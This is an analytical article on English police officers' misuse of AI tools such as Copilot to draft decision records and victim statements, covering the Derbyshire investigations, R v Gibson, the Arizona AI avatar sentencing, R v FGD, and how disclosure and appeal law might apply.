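Concealment may be the most common reason officers lose their jobs. Police Professional's *'Deceitful' officer dismissed for pretending to work* covers a sergeant who faked activity on her computer. The statement on her dismissal acknowledged some mitigating circumstances but called her behaviour "deliberate and deceitful". In a case that sounds similar, eleven Devon and Cornwall officers faced gross misconduct allegations over a macro (a small automated program) that stopped a computer from going to sleep. QEB Hollis Whiteman's *Mark Aldred and Susannah Stevens secure dismissal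 of gross misconduct allegations* reports that the case against four of them failed. That account comes from the barristers' own chambers, and the facts of the two cases may have differed in important ways. But an officer who keeps a screen awake is not necessarily pretending to work, and similarly, one who uses Copilot is not necessarily passing off its output as their own thinking.

An officer who admits what they did may fare better. A Gloucestershire constable looked at police records and dashcam footage of a collision involving a relative, with no policing reason to do so. She admitted it and said she was worried about her relative and wanted to help with an insurance claim. Murie (2025) reported in *Final written warning for Gloucestershire Police officer* that she kept her job with a final written warning. On motive alone, the detective may have a better case than she did, since there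 is no public suggestion of a private purpose.

### The warning about "accidental" misconduct

On 13 October 2026, nine days before its statement on the detective, the IOPC warned that officers risked "accidental" misconduct through AI. A pure accident would rarely justify disciplinary action, but an officer can do something on purpose without realising that it breaks a rule. For example, an officer might paste a victim's statement into Copilot to get a summary, sincerely believing that an approved tool is a safe place for it.

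The warning could help either side. It supports the view that well-meaning officers can get into trouble with these tools, which fits an argument that the detective misunderstood the conditions, but it also makes clear that good intentions are not a complete defence. It came almost four months after the referral, so it can't show what the detective knew at the time. Anyone who does the same thing after the warning will find it much harder to plead ignorance.

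### Other disciplinary cases involving AI

There are few precedents. Greater Manchester Police's *Freedom of Information Request* (2026) reports no disciplinary proceedings over the misuse of AI at work between January 2023 and May 2026, the same answer Dorset Police gave. Greater Manchester is one of the largest forces in the country, so its lack of proceedings is more striking than Dorset's.

Both forces counted disciplinary proceedings, so their answers leave out officers who got advice or went through reflective practice, as well as investigations that hadn't yet led to proceedings. Derbyshire referred the detective in late June, so on what is publicly known about that case, even Derbyshire could have answered "none" for the same period.

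At least one other officer has been investigated over their use of Copilot. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes an officer who used it to write a victim personal statement, a victim's account of how a crime affected them. The officer's force had taken them off frontline duties and was examining their conduct in that case and others. Dolan and Hill don't name the force, so it is unclear whether this is a further case or one already public.

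That officer had told Copilot to aim for the highest possible sentence. A panel would easily see what was wrong with that instruction, but the example would be almost no help in judging a detective who asked for help with a risk assessment. If the detective's case reaches a hearing, the panel may have to decide without a close precedent how much of an investigator's thinking Copilot can do before the officer is failing in their duty.

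## The criminal investigation of another Derbyshire officer and its effect on court cases

The other officer's case concerns documents that prosecutors read when deciding whether to charge someone and judges read when deciding how long to imprison them. If the allegations are true, the harm could extend to people already in prison.

### What the force and the press have said

Derbyshire Constabulary announced in June 2026 that it was investigating an officer over an alleged offence of perverting the course of justice. The officer had allegedly used AI systems to create evidential material "in a number of cases". Nobody had been arrested at that point, but the force had taken the officer off frontline duties until the investigation ends. Police Professional reported that this was thought to be the first case of its kind in UK criminal justice.

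The more striking claims come from unnamed sources in the press. According to Irish Legal News' *England*, the officer, a detective, allegedly used an AI chatbot to prepare victim statements and case summaries for prosecutors. He allegedly told it to make the statements as powerful as possible and to produce material that would support a charge. One source said he had used "good-sounding words" to get outcomes he believed were justified. He had worked on a number of rape investigations, and several rape convictions are under review. The force's June statement mentions none of these claims, and the CPS has not disclosed how many convictions are involved.

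Irish Legal News also described the officer as suspended. The force said only that the officer was off frontline duties, which could mean a desk job.

A CPS spokesperson said prosecutors were engaging with defence teams and the courts "in appropriate cases", according to Boing Boing's *British police officer accused of using AI to fabricate evidence*. That wording suggests the CPS doesn't expect every case the officer worked on to need attention. Alex Murray of PoliceAI said in June that he knew of no prosecution that had collapsed because of AI misuse.

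The officer was still under criminal investigation on 25 August, when Police Professional reported on the case again, and no arrest or charge had become public by early December. The lack of an arrest is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence, because police can interview a suspect who attends voluntarily, and a force can search its own computers without searching anyone's home.

### What prosecutors would have to prove

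Perverting the course of justice is a common law offence, meaning judges developed it and no Act of Parliament defines it. The prosecution must prove that the defendant did something that tended to pervert the course of justice, and that they intended it to. The course of justice includes both the court case and a police investigation that could lead to a prosecution. The act doesn't have to succeed, so an officer who knowingly sends prosecutors a false statement can commit the offence even if a lawyer quickly spots the problem. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, though judges usually impose far less.

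Believing that the suspect is guilty is no defence, because someone who invents evidence against a guilty man still intends to mislead the court. If the officer did want outcomes he thought were justified, that might explain his motive.

A jury at Southwark Crown Court convicted a police officer of this offence in December 2025, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R v Lauren Evans*. The officer lost her job after the conviction, and the Attorney General asked the Court of Appeal to review her sentence, arguing that it was too lenient.

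How the offence applies to AI-written material depends on what the officer was trying to do. Suppose a woman tells the police that somebody pushed her over outside her flat at night. She says it was dark, but she thinks the person was her neighbour.

An officer could have Copilot write that a witness saw a neighbour's face clearly under a street light, knowing that the witness never said so. Sending that invented evidence to prosecutors would almost certainly be a crime.

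Another officer might ask Copilot to make the victim's statement as strong as possible. Copilot leaves out that it was dark and changes "I think it was him" to "it was him". Nothing in the statement is wholly made up, but a prosecutor would badly overestimate how well she saw her attacker. This could be a crime if the officer meant to mislead. But it is close to the everyday police work of turning a rambling account into clear sentences, and a defence lawyer would say that this officer had merely done it too enthusiastically.

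A third officer might ask Copilot for a fair summary, get one that leaves out "I think", and send it without checking. That is careless and could be misconduct, but it isn't this offence, because the officer didn't intend to mislead anyone.

The second and third officers could end up with identical statements, which would put the neighbour in the same danger. Nobody could tell from the wording which officer had tried to endanger him. The prompts might show it, so they are probably the most important evidence in the Derbyshire case.

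Sara Ellis, an American federal judge, has dealt with something closer to carelessness. She found discrepancies between immigration agents' reports on their use of force and the body camera footage, Fortune (2025) reported. In one video, she saw an agent give ChatGPT a brief description and several images and ask it for a narrative. She wrote in a footnote to her 223-page opinion that this undermined the agents' credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports." Her comments concerned whether to believe the agents, not whether they had committed a crime.

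### How the case differs from the detective's

| | The detective | The other officer |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged act | Using Copilot to help make and justify decisions and assess risk, and entering case information | Using AI systems to create evidential material |
| Investigating body | The IOPC | Derbyshire Constabulary, working with the CPS |
| Who would decide the case | A misconduct panel | A jury, if the CPS brings a charge |
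| Standard of proof | More likely than not | The jury must be sure |
| Most serious outcome | Dismissal and a place on the barred list | Imprisonment, with dismissal very likely to follow |

The force is investigating its own officer for a crime, while the IOPC is handling a disciplinary matter, though one might expect the reverse. The IOPC probably knows about both cases, because forces have to refer serious corruption, which normally includes attempts to pervert the course of justice. Derbyshire's June statement didn't mention a referral.

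The other officer could also face misconduct proceedings, even if acquitted. The detective's case would become criminal only if there were evidence that the detective tried to mislead a court or an investigation, for example by presenting invented reasons as genuine. Nobody has publicly alleged this.

### R v Jerome Gibson

On 22 September 2026, the Court of Appeal ruled on an AI-written victim personal statement. Dolan and Hill, barristers who specialise in police law, report that Jerome Gibson had pleaded guilty to causing grievous bodily harm, threatening someone with a bladed article and two offences of damaging property, and had been sentenced to 44 months in prison. He sought permission to appeal against the sentence, partly because the prosecution had relied on a victim personal statement that a police officer had produced with Copilot.

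The officer had uploaded the transcript of the victim's interview and asked Copilot for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible". It was to concentrate on the knife offence but also cover the rest of the abuse. The officer pasted in part of the sentencing guideline and told Copilot to make the statement meet "the higher harm category". The officer said they wanted to get the highest sentence and for the statement to be tear-jerking enough "to make a judge or reader weep when reading."

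The reference to the harm category is arguably worse than the request for tears, because the officer chose the category first and then asked Copilot to describe a victim who fit it. In England and Wales, a judge usually starts by deciding how much harm the offence caused and how blameworthy the offender was, and the guideline gives a starting point for the sentence for each combination. The judge is supposed to learn about the harm from the victim before choosing the category.

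Gibson nevertheless lost on this ground. The sentencing judge had seen that the statement was closer to advocacy than to a victim's account, and used only the details that Gibson had worn a balaclava and that the victim had feared he meant to kill her. She had said both in her interview, so Copilot had not made them up. The Court of Appeal concluded that the statement had not increased the sentence.

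The prosecution was lucky that the officer's prompt asked for so much. The judge noticed the rhetoric, but not necessarily the use of AI, and the police supervisors in Adams's American study couldn't identify AI-assisted reports. If the officer had prompted for a plain, restrained statement that happened to fit the higher category, it might have gone unnoticed.

The court called the officer's conduct "deplorable". It said that police officers must never write witness statements "in this way" and that nobody should use such statements in a criminal case.

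"In this way" could mean two things. On a broad reading, officers can't use generative AI to write statements at all, which would rule out tools like ADA, the Hertfordshire system that drafted statements from recorded interviews. On a narrow reading, the court was condemning statements written to get a result. Dolan and Hill favour the narrow reading. They argue that the problem was the officer's corruption of the evidence, and that AI was simply the means. They point out that officers have always written statements for witnesses, which is proper as long as the contents are the witness's own uninfluenced account and the witness checks the statement and signs it as true. They also cite a 2013 civil case that didn't involve AI, *JD Wetherspoon v Harris*, in which a judge struck out parts of witness statements because lawyers had filled them with argument.

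The narrow reading fits the facts better, since the court was considering an extreme prompt and didn't need to decide about neutral ones. A cautious force would still follow the broad reading until a court rules otherwise. Legislation doesn't settle the point, since the UK has no statute specifically about AI in criminal proceedings, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United Kingdom*. Dolan and Hill suggest changing the declaration of truth at the end of a statement so that the person signing confirms that the words are their own and not AI's.

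No reliable source says that the officer in *Gibson* is the other Derbyshire officer, and Dolan and Hill don't name the force. Both officers came off frontline duties and are under investigation over several cases, and the press claims about powerful victim statements closely resemble the *Gibson* prompt. But officers across the country have Copilot, and more than one of them may have misused it in the same way.

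### The Arizona sentence

Eight days after *Gibson*, an American court reached the opposite result in *State v. Horcasitas*. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At sentencing, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI recreation of her brother spoke to the court and forgave his killer. Wales wrote the script herself, she told Gault (2026) in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*. PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) quotes her as saying, "Our goal was to make the judge cry."

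The judge, Todd Lang, said that he loved the video and that Pelkey's forgiveness felt genuine. He then imposed a sentence of ten and a half years, the longest available. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026).

On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but set the sentence aside. Horcasitas's lawyer hadn't objected to the video at the time, so the court would intervene only for a fundamental error, as *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) explains. The court found such an error because the video presented what Wales imagined her brother would say as if he were saying it. The AI figure said it was an AI recreation but also called itself a true representation of Pelkey, and the court held that no disclaimer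 could cure the error. Real footage of Pelkey in the same video was acceptable.

It is a little odd that a message forgiving a man should have harmed him. Lang even remarked that he hadn't heard Pelkey ask for the maximum. The appeal judges accepted that they couldn't tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but said "there is no question it played a role." Wales disagrees. She told Gault that Lang had spoken for about half an hour and mentioned the video only once, although Bot Mutiny found several references to it in the remarks that the court quoted.

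The English statement was in many ways worse than the Arizona video. A police officer produced the statement and the prosecution presented it as the victim's own, whereas the video was made by a grieving sister who was open about using AI. Gibson would have had the stronger appeal if the courts had been ruling on how badly people had behaved.

The outcome of each case depended on the material the judge had relied on. In *Gibson*, the judge discarded Copilot's writing and kept two facts that anyone could trace to an interview. Lang accepted the AI figure's words as Pelkey's own feelings and had no interview to check them against, because Pelkey was dead.

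The Arizona ruling doesn't bind English courts, and the legal tests differ. But the comparison suggests that reviewers of the Derbyshire cases will need to find out who read each document and what they did because of it. That will be easiest where a judge gave reasons aloud. Prosecutors also record their reasons for charging someone, but juries don't give reasons for their verdicts.

Horcasitas will have a new sentencing hearing, probably before the same judge. Wales plans to read out the same words herself.

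### Finding the affected cases

Neither the force nor the CPS has explained how it is reviewing the other officer's cases. A sensible review would first list every case the officer worked on, then search the officer's AI conversations for each one. Reviewers could then compare any AI-written document with its source, such as a recorded interview. They would need to prioritise people in prison and defendants with a trial coming up.

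If the press is right about the kinds of document, the effects will vary a great deal between cases. A case summary helps a prosecutor decide whether there is enough evidence to charge someone. In a pending case, the prosecutor can go back to the original evidence and decide again. In a finished case, the jury will normally have heard from the witnesses and never seen the summary, so a slanted summary doesn't by itself make the verdict wrong. The exception is when the summary hid something important, such as a witness changing her story, and nobody told the defence about it.

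Guilty pleas are more worrying, because a defendant who reads an inflated account of the evidence may plead guilty to get a shorter sentence, and then no jury tests that account.

According to the University of York, the authorities have no legal duty to review past convictions, even when an officer who played a key role in them has gone to prison. Researchers there want to change this with a reform called Trew's Law. Winston Trew was wrongly convicted on the evidence of a corrupt British Transport Police detective, Derek Ridgewell, and waited nearly fifty years for the Court of Appeal to clear him. Since 2018 the court has overturned the convictions of 13 people in cases linked to Ridgewell. They had lived with those convictions for an average of 48 years.

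In Derbyshire the review began before anyone had charged the officer, which is far better. The evidence may also be easier to find than in Ridgewell's case, because using AI can leave a record of prompts.

### What the defence is entitled to see

Under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, the prosecution must disclose any material it isn't using that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining its case or helping the defence. The police have to keep material that may be relevant and tell the prosecutor about it, and the prosecutor decides what meets the test. *Supplying statements to the defence*, guidance from the workplace safety regulator HSE, gives the example of an inspector who takes a statement from someone whose evidence helps the accused and decides not to call that person. The inspector has to tell the defence about them.

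Under the Act's code of practice, investigators should keep draft witness statements whose content differs from the final version. The code was not written with chatbots in mind, but this rule seems to cover a Copilot draft containing the words "it was him", which the officer later corrects to "I think it was him". The prompt that produced the draft is probably relevant too, because it may show that the officer wanted a particular answer.

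Relevant AI chats don't always have to be disclosed to the defence. If an officer asked Copilot to correct the spelling in a statement and it did only that, the prompt would help neither side, but a prompt such as "Make this as damaging as you can" would plainly help the defence. If a force's system deletes chats after 30 days, it could destroy both prompts before a prosecutor learns of them, so officers need to save relevant chats with the case material.

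Decision records are often relevant, especially when they explain why the police dropped a line of enquiry. They can also contain details that would endanger people, such as an informant's identity or a witness's new address. The prosecution can black out irrelevant details and can ask a judge for permission to withhold sensitive material that would otherwise go to the defence.

The duty to disclose continues after the trial. If the police or the CPS later find something that might cast doubt on a conviction, they should consider disclosing it to the convicted person. They don't have to hand over the whole file just because the person asks. But a prisoner's lawyer who knew that the other officer had worked on the case would have a good reason to ask whether AI had written any of the file.

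Failing to disclose evidence can be more damaging than using AI. Horcasitas was tried twice because a court threw out the first jury's guilty verdicts. Bot Mutiny reported that prosecutors had withheld text messages from the victim's phone.

### Excluding evidence, stopping a trial and quashing a conviction

| What the court can do | Test |
|---|---|
| Exclude a piece of prosecution evidence | Would admitting it make the proceedings so unfair that the court ought not to? |
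| Stop the prosecution (a stay) | Is a fair trial impossible, or would it offend the court's sense of justice to try the defendant at all? |
| Quash a conviction | Is the conviction unsafe? |
| Change a sentence on appeal | Should the court have sentenced the offender differently? |

Section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 sets the test for excluding evidence. A judge can consider how the police obtained the evidence, but bad behaviour by an officer isn't enough unless it makes the proceedings unfair.

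Courts stop a prosecution only as a last resort. On 4 June 2026, the Court of Appeal decided *R v FGD*, a rape case in which the complainant had used AI to prepare for cross-examination. A download of their phone contained a summary of their account and 24 questions a defence lawyer might ask, with suggested answers. Coaching a witness is forbidden in criminal trials, whether a person or a program does it. The trial judge decided that a fair trial had become impossible and stopped the case.

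The Court of Appeal reversed this and ordered a retrial. The complainant had described the alleged rape in a recorded police interview, apparently years before using AI, so the main evidence was unaffected. Only the answers in cross-examination were in doubt. The jury could read the AI documents, hear the complainant questioned about them and get a firm warning from the judge. The court added that coaching normally happens in private, but here there was a complete record of what the AI had supplied.

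The defence had a respectable counterargument. Jurors would have to work out which answers came from memory and which from the AI, and the complainant might not know either. The only other effective remedy was to exclude the complainant's evidence, which would have ended the trial anyway because the prosecution had no other witnesses. The Court of Appeal had more faith in juries. It also suggested that police chiefs, the CPS and the committee that writes the criminal procedure rules consider how to regulate AI, because the case was "unlikely to be an isolated example." The other Derbyshire officer's case became public eight days later.

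*FGD* makes it harder to argue that using AI automatically makes a trial unfair, but it concerned a witness acting alone. When a police officer misuses AI, the defence can also argue that the state has behaved so badly that the prosecution should not continue, even if a fair trial is still possible. Courts rarely accept this argument, and it would require misconduct much worse than an unchecked summary, such as a deliberate attempt to fabricate the central evidence.

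The Court of Appeal can consider new evidence and quash a conviction it finds unsafe, without deciding that the person is innocent. Someone who has already lost an appeal usually has to apply to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send the case back to the court if there is a real possibility that the conviction won't stand. This takes time, as it did in *R v Foran*, where the convictions had depended on confessions described by police officers. Martin Foran applied to the commission in January 2013 after an earlier appeal had failed, and it referred his case a year later because of new doubts about the officers' evidence.

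### A flawed decision record

In the invented pub stabbing, the inspector decided on Saturday to delay R's arrest, but waited until Monday to record the decision and had Copilot supply the reasons. R is now on trial for the stabbing.

The jury would probably never see the entry. It doesn't prove who stabbed anyone, so the prosecution has no reason to use it and the court would have nothing to exclude. If the CCTV clearly shows R with the knife, the entry makes very little difference to whether he is guilty.

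The entry matters more if the case depends on the inspector's word. Suppose the inspector says that R confessed in the police car, and there is no recording. The defence would want the jury to know that the inspector had generated reasons with AI on Monday and presented them as Saturday's thinking. Prosecutors who knew about the entry should disclose it along with the prompt, and the inspector would face a difficult cross-examination.

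The prompt could also reveal a gap in the investigation. If the inspector had told Copilot that a second witness named a different man, and neither the decision record nor the papers given to the defence mentioned this, R would have a serious ground of appeal. His conviction might be unsafe because the jury never heard about the other suspect, which would be a bigger problem than the Copilot reasons.

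A flawed record might also undermine an arrest. In English law an arresting officer must personally have reasonable grounds for suspicion, so reasons that Copilot supplied two days later can't justify the arrest. If the arrest was unlawful, R could ask the judge to exclude what the police found on him, though judges often admit reliable evidence, such as a bloodstained knife, despite police mistakes.

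Convictions would therefore stand in most cases where AI wrote the reasons in a decision record. If the allegations against the detective are true, this is some reassurance about the detective's cases, but only if prosecutors and defence lawyers can see the Copilot conversations.

### A flawed victim statement

The effect on a case depends on which kind of statement is at fault. A victim personal statement normally affects the sentence but not the conviction, because the judge considers it only after a guilty plea or verdict. If the prosecution discovers before the hearing that Copilot wrote the statement, it can simply withdraw it and ask the victim for a new one. If the discovery comes later, *Gibson* suggests that the Court of Appeal will look at which parts the judge used and whether they were true. If the judge quoted Copilot's most moving line while increasing the sentence, the offender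 would have a much stronger appeal than Gibson had.

If the problem in some of the Derbyshire rape cases is the victim personal statement, headlines about "convictions under review" may overstate what is at risk. Defence lawyers would argue, with some justification, that an officer willing to slant one document may have slanted others.

A witness statement about the crime itself can affect the verdict. The risk is greatest when the court reads the statement aloud without calling the witness, for example because both sides agreed to it or the witness has died. The jury would then hear Copilot's words as evidence. If the judge learned of this during the trial, the obvious course would be to exclude the statement or call the witness. If it came out afterwards and the case had depended on that statement, the conviction could well be unsafe.

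The witness usually comes to court, and in rape cases the jury generally watches a recorded interview as her main evidence. Everyone can then compare the written statement with the recording, as in *FGD*. For less serious crimes, the officer's typed statement may be the only full account from the time, so a slanted draft can be impossible to correct.

Slanted drafting can also harm the victim. The woman outside her flat told the police that she thought it was her neighbour. Copilot changed this to "it was him", and she signed the statement because she was upset and trusted the officer. At the trial she says, honestly, that she only thinks it was him. The defence barrister reads out her signed statement and asks why she has changed her story.
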